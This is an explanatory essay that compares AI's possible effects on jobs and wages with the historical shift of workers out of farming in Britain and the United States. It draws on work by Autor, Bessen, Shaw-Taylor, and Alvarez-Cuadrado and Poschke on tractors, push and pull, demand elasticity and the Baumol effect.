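# AI and the value of human labour: the comparison with the shift out of farming

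## What does the comparison with farming claim?

The share of United States workers employed in agriculture fell from 41 per cent in 1900 to 2 per cent in 2000, mostly because of new technology, according to the labour economist David Autor (2015) in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*. *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment* (Kassel, 2023), which counts jobs rather than workers, reports 2.6 million on-farm jobs in 2022, or 1.2 per cent of the total. Despite this fall in farm work, the share of the population in paid work rose over the twentieth century, and unemployment went up and down with the business cycle but showed no long-run increase.

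Many economists and technologists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to repeat this history. They think it will take over most of the work in some sector, probably software first, and that the people who did that work will eventually find other jobs. People reasoned the same way about earlier technology. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission because productivity seemed to be rising so fast that it might outstrip the demand for labour. Its members concluded, as Autor recounts, that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". They also recommended a guaranteed minimum income for every family, which suggests they expected the adjustment to cause some hardship.

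The economist Alex Imas gives the fullest current version of the comparison in *What will be scarce?*. He argues that the forces that moved Americans off the farms will move people out of work that AI can do and into work that customers value partly because a person does it. Bank of America's economists used the same history in a report of 28 April 2026 to counter what they called the "Armageddon narrative". They pointed out that farming had gone from roughly 40 per cent of American jobs to 1 per cent, and that 60 per cent of today's jobs did not exist in 1940 (summarised in Lichtenberg 2026, *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, makes a looser version of the comparison in *The Gentle Singularity*. He writes that a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago would look at much of today's work and "say we have fake jobs", and that the jobs of the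 far future may look just as fake to us.

The rival comparison is with the horses that worked on the same farms. American farms had 21.6 million work animals in 1900 and 3 million working horses and mules in 1960 (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005, *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*). The essay *Technological Unemployment* (2018) explains that horses could have stayed in work at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. The mechanisation of farming therefore supports either comparison, depending on whether one follows the animals or the farm hands, who could still do work that other employers wanted.

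### The argument in five steps

As a list of premises, the comparison looks like this:

1. A technology makes one sector far more productive.
2. Demand for the sector's output grows more slowly than its productivity, so the sector needs fewer workers.
3. Buyers spend what they save on other things.
4. Producing those other things still takes people.
5. Employment and wages therefore recover.

Economists call the long-run movement of workers and spending between sectors "structural change". Farming went through the whole sequence, but these are separate claims, and each could be true of farming and false of AI.

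Nobody knows how much AI will raise productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), from the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, gives estimates that run from about 1 per cent added to US output over ten years to as much as 45 per cent. The Council's economists think that AI investment has already ruled out the lowest few figures. If the true figure is near the bottom of the range, AI will probably not empty any large sector of its workers, and there will be little for the comparison to explain.

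The sector then sheds workers only if output per worker grows faster than purchases. If output per worker doubles while purchases rise by half, three-quarters of the old workforce can produce everything that buyers want. If purchases triple instead, the sector needs half as many workers again. The Council's economists think that AI could have this second effect in some occupations. They call it Jevons' paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines raised coal consumption. For the paradox to hold for workers, AI must make them much more productive, the savings must reach customers as lower prices, and purchases must then grow faster than output per worker. The Council's example is radiology, where forecasters once expected AI to replace people and where employment is now historically high. In such occupations the comparison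 with farming would fail, because nobody would have to leave.

The historical record is most reassuring about how people spend the savings. When cars displaced the trades that depended on horses, motels and fast-food restaurants opened to serve motorists. People with higher incomes also bought more restaurant meals and haircuts, which were unrelated to cars. Autor calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the income of an average worker in 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Few people chose to do this, because they wanted more things and kept working to pay for them.

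That record comes from a period when most people who gained from cheaper goods also lived on wages. Imas has described a different case, in which AI does most work and the income goes to owners of capital who already have nearly everything they want, while the people who lost their jobs have nothing to spend. Demand could then collapse and the economy could shrink. Imas does not expect this, because the wish for status and exclusive things is hard to satisfy, but the possibility shows that cheaper production does not guarantee spending elsewhere.

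Most of the dispute with those who compare workers with horses is about whether the other work will still need people. One scenario in Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) is that human labour becomes completely obsolete. The Council of Economic Advisers relies on the farming comparison, citing a figure of 43 per cent for 1860. (That figure comes from a count by occupation and is not comparable with the 41 per cent for 1900.) But its economists say AI could break the pattern if it comes to work as independently as people do, or if it raises productivity dramatically without creating new demand for labour. Bank of America's economists have a similar reservation about agentic AI (systems that carry out long chains of steps on their own), which they describe as "AI as worker itself".

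A common reply is that much of the economy is physical. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, writes that machines would have to do things like cut hair and soothe a crying toddler before they could take over completely. The reply is sound, but for haircuts it holds only as long as robots remain worse or more expensive than people. For the toddler it may hold even after that, if parents would prefer a person to an equally capable machine. Altman relies on this kind of preference when he writes that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and do not care much about machines.

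Even if there is plenty of work elsewhere, wages may not recover, because displaced workers compete with those already in the trades they enter. Autor's extreme case is estate agency in the United States, where rising house prices drew in so many new agents that the average agent gained nothing. Displaced workers may also lack the skills that pay well in the growing trades. A construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally see wages fall as excavators come into use, however well the industry does. Autor, who is generally optimistic about automation, concedes that no economic law guarantees every adult a living from "sound mind and good character".

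### Three meanings of "the value of labour"

People who argue about whether AI will destroy the value of labour often have different quantities in mind. One is the wage, adjusted for prices. Another is the chance of having a job. A third is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to owners of capital and land.

The labour share and labour income can move in different directions. Suppose that a country's output doubles from 100 to 200 while the labour share falls from 60 per cent to 40 per cent. Labour income is the share multiplied by output, so it rises from 60 to 80. Workers as a group are a third better off, although the income of owners has tripled, from 40 to 120. In this example, the labour share would have to fall below 30 per cent for labour income to fall.

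If 100 people had jobs before the change and 80 have them afterwards, average pay among those still working rises by two-thirds, from 0.6 to 1.0, while the other 20 earn nothing. Labour in this country has become much more valuable judged by the wage, but less valuable judged by the chance of a job or by the labour share. An optimist and a pessimist using different measures could therefore both describe this economy accurately and believe that they disagreed.

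Wages and employment have moved in opposite directions within individual occupations. Imas summarises two cases from Autor and Thompson. Accounting software took over the simpler parts of bookkeeping, so the remaining work was more specialised, wages rose and fewer people qualified. Inventory systems took over the harder parts of warehouse work, so more people could do what remained, and employment grew while wages fell.

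The farming argument's conclusion is about jobs and wages. Its five steps do not imply that the labour share will hold up, and the more careful writers who use it do not claim that it will. Imas writes that the share may well shrink, and claims only that it will not shrink to zero. According to PYMNTS's *BofA Economists See AI Creating New Types of Jobs*, the Bank of America economists Claudio Irigoyen and Antonio Gabriel argued in March 2026 that a large gain in productivity would raise total output even if labour's share of income declined. That is true but only weakly reassuring, because higher total output is compatible with labour income of either 80 or 40 in the example above.

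### Why software is the first candidate

A task is a single step in producing something, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A programmer's job, for example, includes finding out what a client wants, writing code, testing it, fixing it and explaining delays to the client. Automation means that machines take over a task from people. A job can therefore survive the automation of several of its tasks, with the worker spending more time on the rest.

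Software is an obvious candidate for a shift like the one out of farming because so many of its tasks suit present AI. Code is text, so a language model can write it without physical work. A computer can also run and test the code, which reveals many mistakes quickly and cheaply, both while developers train a model and while customers use it. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems taken from real software projects, the best AI score rose from 4 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2024, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. The Council also cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found falling employment among early-career workers in coding and customer service, two occupations with high AI exposure (an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up). Other research that the Council cites found no link between exposure and unemployment.

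Software is a poor match for farming in size. Farming employed two in five American workers in 1900, whereas software development employs at most a few in every hundred today. If AI eliminated jobs in software but nowhere else, the rest of the economy could probably absorb the programmers without much trouble, though the change might be hard for them personally.

But there is little reason to expect AI to stop there, because it is probably a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam and electricity are the standard examples. Kishtainy thinks AI is likely another, and that it is also a new method of invention. The Bank of America Institute's *Adaptability is the new job security* (2026) likewise treats AI as a general shock to cognitive work rather than as automation confined to one sector.

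This generality is the biggest problem for the comparison. A tractor could plough, but it could not do the factory or office jobs that former farm workers and their children took up. An AI system that can do nearly everything a programmer does may also be able to do much of the accounting, legal drafting or project management that a redundant programmer might try next. The Bank of America researchers expect demand to shift towards healthcare, elder care and education, where human contact and trust matter and automation is difficult. Whether these fields could employ everyone who needed work, and at what pay, is a harder question than the one farm workers' children faced, because no machine could then do the whole of a factory or office job.

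## When and why did workers leave farming?

In Britain, much of the move out of farming came before machines arrived. The share of working men who farmed fell from 64 per cent in 1600 to 42 per cent in 1740, according to the University of Cambridge's *‘Nation of makers’*, a 2024 summary of a project that has spent more than twenty years collecting records of people's occupations. Textbooks usually date the Industrial Revolution, with its mills and steam engines, to the later eighteenth century.

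The project's director, Leigh Shaw-Taylor, in *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?*, gives a longer series for England and Wales:

| Year | Share of working men in farming |
|---|---|
| 1381 | 78% |
| 1601 | 64% |
| 1701 | 47% |
| 1761 | 43% |
| 1813–20 | 42% |
| 1851 | 28% |
| 1911 | 11% |

Farming's share of the workforce stopped falling between about 1730 and 1801 (Shaw-Taylor 2026, *The occupational structure of Britain c.1379-1911*). The first mechanised factories appeared during this pause, which conflicts with the familiar story that factories drew workers off the land. The share of men who made or built things had already risen from 30 per cent in 1601 to 43 per cent in 1701, and it then stayed almost flat until after 1900 (Shaw-Taylor, *When did England and Wales industrialise?*). The men who moved into industry in the seventeenth century worked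 by hand as shoemakers, blacksmiths, carpenters and weavers. Once factories had machines, manufacturing output could grow quickly without a larger share of the workforce. When farming's share began to fall again in the nineteenth century, the jobs that grew were mostly in services, such as shops, domestic service, the professions and transport.

Some workers also moved back into farming, which the national figures don't show. Norfolk was probably the most industrial county in England in 1700, with 63 per cent of its men in industry. Its textile trade then collapsed as the industry became concentrated around the northern coalfields. By the end of the century only 39 per cent of Norfolk men worked in industry, and farming's share had risen from 28 per cent to 51 per cent.

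Shaw-Taylor estimates that 1.7 times as many people farmed in 1851 as in 1600, even though farming's share of the workforce fell from 64 to 28 per cent. These figures imply that the whole workforce roughly quadrupled and that more than four-fifths of the additional workers were employed outside farming. Many individuals left the land, but farming's share fell in this period mainly because a growing population found work elsewhere.

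### How historians count workers without a census

The British census gives usable figures for occupations only from 1841. For the years from 1600 to 1800, the Cambridge historians rely mainly on wills and probate inventories, which are lists of a dead person's goods. These documents usually give the person's occupation, parish and date, and more than a million survive in usable form. But rich people were much more likely to leave one. A farmer was 20 times as likely as a labourer to appear in the records.

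Sebastian Keibek found a way to correct for this. Some parishes have both probate documents and good baptism registers, which include fathers of every class. By comparing the two, he worked out how likely men in each occupation were to leave a probate document, and then reweighted the rest of the data. Suppose one district's documents name 40 farmers and 4 labourers. If farmers were 20 times as likely as labourers to appear, each labourer stands for 20 times as many men as each farmer, and the true ratio is 40 farmers to 80 labourers. Campop, the Cambridge group that hosts the project, uses this method to produce estimates at twenty-year intervals.

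The later figures are more reliable. From 1813 the law required Church of England clergy to record the father's occupation at every baptism. *The creation of a ‘census’ of adult male employment* describes how researchers collected these entries from every parish register for 1813 to 1820, which gave them something close to a census for 1817. The results closely match those of the 1841 census. The figure for 1381 comes only from the poll tax returns that listed occupations consistently, and there are no reliable estimates between then and 1600.

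Two other difficulties affect farming in particular. Keibek, in *The male occupational structure of England and Wales, 1600-1850*, had to decide how to divide the many men recorded only as "labourer" between sectors, since a labourer might work on a farm, a building site or a road. He also had to allow for men with two occupations. A weaver who kept a few cows and helped with the harvest was partly a farm worker, even if the parish clerk recorded him only as a weaver. Other researchers could reasonably make different choices, which I expect would change the exact percentages more than the broad pattern.

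Wallis, Colson and Chilosi used different records for *Structural Change and Economic Growth in the British Economy* (2018), combining their own probate sample with apprenticeship records. They also found that farming's share of English workers fell rapidly between the early seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, though it changed little in Wales.

Estimates differ more for the later period. *Structural Change out of Agriculture* (Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke, 2009) takes its British figures from the economic historian Gregory Clark, in whose series farming's share had fallen to a tenth by 1891. The Cambridge figure for men was still 11 per cent in 1911. Part of the gap may arise because the Cambridge series leaves out women and Scotland. Shaw-Taylor's dispute with Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors is about manufacturing, where he calculates that output per worker grew twice as fast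 during the Industrial Revolution as they estimated. If manufacturing employed a roughly constant share of men while its output grew rapidly, each worker's output must have risen faster than historians had thought.

The biggest gap in the evidence is women's work, for which the project has occupational estimates only from 1851. Shaw-Taylor thinks that between 60 and 80 per cent of adult women worked in 1760 and that only 43 per cent did in 1851, partly because textile production had moved out of the home. Nobody yet knows whether the share of working women who farmed in 1761 was closer to a fifth or three-fifths, and this makes a large difference to any figure for the whole workforce. If there were 70 working women for every 100 working men that year, farming's share of all workers was about 34 per cent at the lower figure and 50 per cent at the higher one.

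### The American case

The United States started with a larger share of its workers in farming, and they left later. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke put farming's share of the US labour force at 73 per cent in 1800 and 2.5 per cent in 2000, with a brief rise during the Great Depression.

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, used census records of occupations to follow the later part of the fall. Farmers and farm labourers made up just over 40 per cent of workers in 1880 and about 3 per cent in 1970. They describe this both as a steady fall of 20 per cent per decade and as a fall of 4 percentage points per decade, but these are different paths. Starting from 41 per cent, a 20 per cent fall each decade would take away 8 points in the first decade and less than 2 in the last, whereas a fall of 4 points each decade would start more slowly and be much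 faster in proportional terms at the end.

The start and end of the series fit either description fairly well. Deming and colleagues, in research published by the Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2024), put the share of workers in farming at 41 per cent in 1880 and 6 per cent in 1960. Autor's figure of 41 per cent for 1900 would suggest that the decline started slowly, but the two counts may not be comparable. Deming and colleagues leave out workers under 18 and over 64, and farm families often relied on workers of those ages.

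The number of American farm workers, unlike the number in Britain before 1851, eventually fell a long way. Figures in *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) imply that it fell from about 13.4 million in 1910 to about 7.1 million in 1960. The tractor was one of the main reasons for this decline.

### What the tractor did

Mechanisation had begun with individual tasks. Farmers once threshed grain by beating it with a flail or using horses. In the 1860s they began to use steam engines, which raised threshing productivity more than a hundredfold, according to Deming and colleagues. Adoption still took about half a century, and faster threshing did not speed up ploughing or weeding.

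The tractor was more versatile, but only after decades of improvement. The petrol tractors of the 1900s were huge machines that could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops. Henry Ford's company began mass-producing a smaller one in 1917. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could work among row crops, and it could also power the equipment it pulled. Rubber tyres followed in 1932, which let farmers use a tractor for haulage and move it easily between distant fields. Olmstead and Rhode's figures show how slowly tractors spread:

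| Year | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 97% |

The two measures differ because large farms bought tractors first and because a tractor supplied far more power than a horse. By 1940, tractors provided more horsepower than animals did, although more than three-quarters of farms still had no tractor. The South lagged furthest behind. In 1950, 72 per cent of farms in the western Midwest had a tractor, compared with 19 per cent in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi.

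Improvements in design explain only part of the delay in adopting tractors. A farmer who already owned healthy horses had little reason to replace them right away, and in 1940 about four-fifths of farms with tractors still kept horses or mules. The prices of horses and their feed also adjusted as tractors spread, which helps explain why earlier studies found little difference in cost between horses and tractors. Small farmers could not always borrow the money for a tractor or make full use of one. Many buyers therefore enlarged their farms, and farming shifted to fewer, larger businesses at the same time. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had added land, on average 120 acres.

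Olmstead and Rhode based their estimate of the labour saved by tractors on a government calculation that, in 1944, tractors saved 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of animal care compared with the years around 1920. They had to assume the tractor's share of the labour saved over the next fifteen years, because new harvesting machines were spreading at the same time and many of them needed a tractor. In their cautious estimate, they credit the tractor with three-quarters of the hours saved before harvest and none of those saved during it.

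On that basis, by 1960 tractors were saving at least 3.44 billion hours a year, equivalent to about 1.72 million full-time workers, or 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. More generous assumptions would raise the share to roughly a third. Most of the remaining fall must have had other causes, including other machines, higher crop yields and the attraction of other jobs.

### Push and pull

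The hours saved do not show why people left. Farmers may have bought tractors and then dismissed workers they no longer needed. Or the workers may have already left for better-paid jobs in town, and farmers bought tractors because they could find nobody to hire. Olmstead and Rhode report that one of the tractor's main attractions was that it let farmers finish their work on time without hired help, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

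Economists call these explanations "labour push" and "labour pull". In the push account, farming becomes more productive but demand for food does not rise as much, so farms need fewer workers. In the pull account, industry becomes more productive and draws workers away with higher wages. In both accounts, farming's share of employment and output falls, and wages rise in town and country. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke looked at prices to tell the two apart.

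Suppose that in a month a farm worker can grow ten sacks of grain and a town worker can make ten coats. If workers can move freely between the two jobs, a coat will trade for one sack, because at any other price one job would pay better and people would move into it. If farming improves so that each farm worker grows twenty sacks, a coat will trade for two sacks. If coat-making improves instead, so that each town worker makes twenty coats, a coat will trade for half a sack. A fall in the price of manufactured goods relative to food is therefore a sign of pull, and a rise is a sign of push.

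The model behind this test is simple enough to write down. If each extra worker adds as much output as the last, farming's share of workers is:

(α + γ/A + αμ/M) / (1 + α)

A is output per farm worker and M is output per worker elsewhere. γ is the minimum food people need, and α is the weight they give to food beyond that minimum. μ stands for things households provide for themselves, such as clothes washed by hand.

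When farm productivity (A) rises, fewer workers can grow the food people need (γ), so γ/A shrinks. This pushes workers out of farming. When industrial productivity (M) rises, μ/M shrinks because what households make for themselves (μ) matters less relative to what industry can offer. Households then buy more from industry, and the demand pulls workers into it. Better farming would not move anyone off the land if γ were zero, nor would better industry if μ were zero.

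The price test is less clear-cut when each extra worker adds less output than the one before. As people leave the land, the last worker on each farm adds more output, which by itself makes food cheaper relative to manufactured goods. A fall in the relative price of manufactured goods is therefore strong evidence that industry was improving faster than farming, but a small rise is ambiguous.

Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke first checked the method on the United States, which has separate estimates of productivity. Manufactured goods became steadily cheaper relative to farm goods until 1918, fluctuated until the end of the Second World War and then became more expensive. The productivity estimates fit this pattern. From 1820 to 1948, productivity grew about 1 percentage point a year faster outside farming than in farming. After 1948, farm productivity grew faster, at 1.7 per cent a year against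 1.4 per cent outside farming.

*Structural Change Out of Agriculture* (Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke, 2011) extended the test to 12 industrialised countries and concluded that pull dominated until 1920 and push after 1960. It also concluded that pull mattered more early in a country's move out of farming. The working paper version, which covered 13 countries, also found that farming lost workers faster when manufactured goods were relatively cheap. When their relative price was 10 per cent lower, the decline was about a third of a percentage point a year faster. The average decline was 1.8 per cent a year.

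These averages combine very different histories. In the working paper, the relative price of manufactured goods fell in only about half of the observations. It fell fastest in South Korea after 1965 and in Japan after 1960, so pull was apparently strong in both countries while push dominated elsewhere. In Britain it rose by 0.2 per cent a year between 1820 and 1900, which is too little to show whether push or pull dominated there.

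The model also assumes that each country grows its own food. In a small country open to trade, better farming could draw workers into agriculture, because farmers could sell the surplus abroad. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke defend the assumption by noting that even the United States, the main grain exporter of the late nineteenth century, exported less than 10 per cent of its grain. The assumption is harder to defend for Britain after about 1850, when workers could leave farming partly because imports came to supply a large part of the British diet.

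For seventeenth-century England there is no comparable price test, and historians emphasise different causes. Shaw-Taylor stresses the growing productivity of farms. Famine killed 1 to 2 per cent of the population of England and Wales in 1597–8. When terrible weather ruined harvests in the 1690s, about 10 per cent of people died in Scotland and France but apparently nobody starved in England, even though a much smaller share of its men farmed by then. Industry was still low-productivity handwork. These points suggest that workers were pushed out of farming. Wallis and colleagues, however, associate the same shift with rising productivity in farming "and especially" in industry, which sounds more like a pull into industry.

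### Were machines the driver?

Some economists give machines a larger role than the push and pull evidence might suggest. In *Capital Embodied Structural Change*, Caunedo and Keller (2023) measured technical progress in equipment by how quickly equipment prices fell, after adjusting for quality. When they removed the differences between sectors in other kinds of technical progress from their model of the US economy from 1948 to 2020, cheaper and better equipment alone still produced the whole observed movement of employment out of farming.

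Equipment prices fell more slowly in farming than in manufacturing or services, but equipment had a large effect on farm employment because farmers could substitute machines for workers more easily than other employers could. Alvarez-Cuadrado, Long and Poschke similarly concluded that this flexibility was an important reason American workers left farming.

The result is fragile, though. When Caunedo and Keller held fixed the share of each sector's income that goes to owners of capital, equipment explained only about 60 per cent of the movement. An earlier presentation by Caunedo (2023) gave a range of 35 to 90 per cent. The model also produced the full movement out of farming when equipment improved only in manufacturing, or only in services, so the result does not identify farm machinery in particular as the cause. Herrendorf, Herrington and Valentinyi, in *Sectoral Technology and Structural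 Transformation*, studied the same post-war economy and concluded that the main cause was differences between sectors in technology that makes each worker more productive.

Farms can also mechanise because workers are leaving. *The Origins of Structural Transformation* (Caunedo, Felix and Manysheva, 2025) models what happens in Brazil when it becomes cheaper to start businesses outside farming. In the model, workers leave the land, some farms close and the others mechanise. If farms in the model cannot mechanise, far fewer workers leave. Opportunities outside farming can therefore start the process and machines can amplify it, so it is difficult to say what percentage of the departures each caused.

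### What this means for the comparison with AI

Caunedo and Keller's data begin in 1948, when the American shift out of farming was nearly over, and the movement they explain involves only about 4 per cent of all workers. In Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke's figures, farming's share of the US labour force had already fallen to 10 per cent by 1955. They find that push dominated after 1960, but that period therefore accounts for less than 10 of the roughly 70 percentage points that farming lost after 1800. For most of the earlier decline, productivity was growing faster outside farming, and other employers were competing for farm workers and their children.

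The usual comparison with AI starts from push, where technology reduces an industry's need for workers. In farming, push was strongest late in the process, when about nine in ten American workers already had jobs elsewhere. Software, with its small workforce, resembles farming at that late stage. The earlier and much larger movement out of farming depended on pull from other industries, which were becoming more productive and still needed people to do the work. If AI raises productivity in those industries mainly by replacing their workers, the pull will be much weaker.

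## Why does a more productive sector end up with fewer workers?

A sector loses workers only if its output per worker grows faster than its sales, and sales depend partly on how much more people buy when the product becomes cheaper. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent.

The economist James Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, uses cloth as an example. If one worker makes A yards a year, an industry that sells q yards a year needs q/A workers. If firms compete and wages are their only cost, the price of a yard is the yearly wage divided by A. A tenfold rise in A therefore cuts the price to a tenth if the wage stays the same.

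If the elasticity is e at every price, purchases grow in proportion to A^e. Dividing by A gives the number of workers:

employment = constant × A^(e − 1)

For small changes, this means that one per cent more output per worker changes employment by e − 1 per cent. A tenfold rise in output per worker has these effects:

| Price elasticity (e) | Purchases | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times the old level | 20% of the old level |
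| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times the old level |

At an elasticity of 0.3, the industry sells twice as much as before but still loses four-fifths of its workers, so growing sales do not show that jobs are safe. At an elasticity of 1.5, it needs more than three times as many workers as before. The Jevons paradox is this elastic case, where elasticity is above one.

### When the formula fails

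The formula holds only if prices fall in step with productivity. If a monopolist kept the old price after productivity rose tenfold, it would sell no more than before and need a tenth of the workers, whatever the elasticity of demand. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, checked this condition for two American industries by comparing output per hour with the ratio of wages to prices. These measures moved together closely in cotton textiles (a correlation of 0.98) and less closely in steel (0.88), where energy and materials became a larger share of costs after 1974.

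Costs other than wages matter more as automation advances. Suppose a product costs $100 to make, of which $90 is wages and $10 is machinery, and that e is 1.5. A tenfold rise in output per worker cuts the wage cost to $9 and the total to $19. Purchases rise about 12 times, so employment grows by a fifth, whereas it would roughly triple if wages were the only cost. After a hundredfold rise, the product costs $10.90 and employment is only 28 per cent of its original level. By then most of the cost is machinery, so saving more labour hardly lowers the price. Elastic demand can therefore protect jobs for a while and then stop doing so, even if customers remain just as responsive to price.

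Above all, the formula holds only if every unit of output requires some human work. A large enough increase in sales can still create jobs for weavers if a loom needs a hundredth of a weaver's time, but not if it needs no weaver at all. Full automation has been rare. Bessen compared the 271 occupations in the 1950 census with those of 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation. Others, such as telegraph operator, disappeared because people stopped wanting the service.

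Bessen expected AI to follow the same pattern of partial automation for another 10 or 20 years, because the AI of 2018 failed badly at many tasks in most jobs. That reason is much weaker now. If AI takes over the last human tasks in an occupation, the price elasticity of demand for the occupation's output no longer affects how many people it employs.

### Cloth, steel and cars

The table above treats elasticity as fixed, but in the industries that Bessen studied it fell greatly. In American cotton textiles, output per hour rose nearly 30-fold during the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the industry needed far more labour. Steel and car making also added workers for decades while their productivity rose quickly.

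Later the same industries shed workers. Makers of cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, while steelworks went from over 500,000 to 100,000. Faster automation does not explain the reversal, because productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates in both periods. Demand had changed, as Bessen's estimates show:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
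|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

In *Automation and jobs*, a summary for general readers, Bessen explains the change using the example of clothing. In the early nineteenth century the average adult owned one set of clothes, so there was a large unmet demand for cloth when it became cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets and were also using cloth for curtains and upholstery, so further price cuts added few sales.

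The underlying idea goes back to Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that people value the same material more in some uses than in others. When cloth is expensive, people buy it only for the uses they value most. Each price cut at first adds many new uses, but once the price is low, few remain to add.

Bessen proves that employment will rise and then fall under several common assumptions about how these values are spread. One of them, the exponential distribution, is easy to calculate. In suitable units, people buy cloth for a fraction exp(−p) of all possible uses when the price is p, and the elasticity is equal to p. With wages constant, the results are:

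| Price | Share of possible uses met | Elasticity | Employment (peak = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 14% | 2 | 74 |
| 1 | 37% | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.5 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.1 | 25 |

In this example, employment grows fivefold as the price falls from 4 to 1, then falls by three-quarters as the price drops to 0.1. The decline begins when people have met little more than a third of their possible uses. An industry can therefore start losing jobs while much demand is still unmet, if customers value the remaining uses too little for price cuts to bring in enough sales.

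Whether an industry gains or loses jobs therefore depends on how elastic demand is at its current stage, while productivity growth sets the pace. Rapid automation creates jobs faster in an industry at the top of the table and destroys them faster in one at the bottom, but it also moves an industry down the table sooner. If AI cut a price in five years by as much as machinery once did in a century, the period of job growth might be very short. Whether programming jobs grow or shrink depends on how far down the table software already is.

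Bessen fitted his curves to the history of the three industries, so their close match to that history is not a successful forecast. Someone watching the cotton trade in 1850 could not have used them to predict the year employment would peak. All three industries also became very large. Long booms in employment would probably be less common in a sample that included products that had little demand even at low prices.

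Imports can also reduce a sector's employment. Bessen calculates that productivity growth without enough extra demand accounts for 71 per cent of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011, and 80 per cent of those lost in steel. For textile jobs lost after 1995, the figure is only 35 per cent. By then Americans were buying clothes made abroad from foreign cloth, and domestic mills had lost many of their customers.

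Bessen also looked for the same pattern in the computer age. He expected computers to eliminate more jobs in manufacturing, because demand for manufactured goods was closer to saturation than demand for most other things. Between 1984 and 2007, computer use was associated with job losses of about 3 per cent a year in manufacturing and job growth of about 1 per cent a year elsewhere. When he allowed for fixed differences between industries, manufacturing still did worse, but computer use was associated with lower employment growth in both groups. The evidence that computers were less harmful to employment outside manufacturing is therefore stronger than the evidence that they created jobs there.

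### Why richer people spend a smaller share on food

In farming, rising incomes mattered as well as prices. In 1857 the statistician Ernst Engel published the finding, now called Engel's law, that richer households spend a smaller share of their income on food. They usually spend more on food in total, but a one per cent rise in income increases their purchases by less than one per cent. Economists describe this as an income elasticity of demand below one.

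Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, estimated these elasticities from surveys of American households between 1999 and 2010. For the average household, they found 0.37 for food eaten at home, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. If the food figure held while a household doubled its total spending, its spending on food at home would rise by about 29 per cent, and a food share of 10 per cent would fall to about 6.5 per cent.

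People can eat only so much, but as they get richer they can spend more on better meals. When a household eats out more often, much of its extra spending on food goes to cooks and waiters and relatively little to farmers. Comin and colleagues count restaurant meals as services.

Higher incomes did help farm employment, but only a little. Suppose that output per farm worker rises tenfold while wages everywhere triple and other prices stay the same. The price of food falls to three-tenths of its old level, rather than one-tenth, because farms have to pay the higher wage. With a price elasticity of 0.3 and an income elasticity of 0.5, people buy about 2.5 times as much food. Farming keeps about 25 per cent of its workers, compared with 20 per cent if wages had not risen.

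A good can change from a luxury to a necessity as a country gets richer. Comin and colleagues estimate that manufactured goods had an income elasticity of 1.15 in Tanzania in 2000 and 0.95 in the Netherlands. As incomes grew, manufacturing's share of spending would therefore rise in Tanzania and fall in the Netherlands. This helps explain why factory employment grew as countries moved out of farming and later shrank.

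### Slow sectors and the Baumol effect

The same reasoning applies to the whole economy. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, William Baumol (1967) divided economic activities into those where output per hour keeps rising and those where it can hardly rise. His extreme example of the second kind was a horn quintet. A half-hour performance takes five players, or two and a half hours of labour, and audiences would object to any attempt to use less.

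Musicians' wages still have to rise roughly in line with other people's, or musicians would take other jobs. If wages and factory productivity both grow by 2 per cent a year, the labour cost of a factory good stays constant while that of a concert rises by 2 per cent a year. After 50 years the concert costs 2.7 times as much, though listeners whose wages have risen at the same rate can still afford it. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which work whose productivity grows slowly becomes relatively more expensive and often takes up a larger share of spending.

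Higher productivity in one sector can move workers into another. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half in factories and half in services, and factory productivity rises tenfold. If people want goods and services in the same proportions as before, about 91 workers will end up in services and 9 in factories. The output of each sector grows by only 82 per cent, because services still need as many workers as before for each unit of output.

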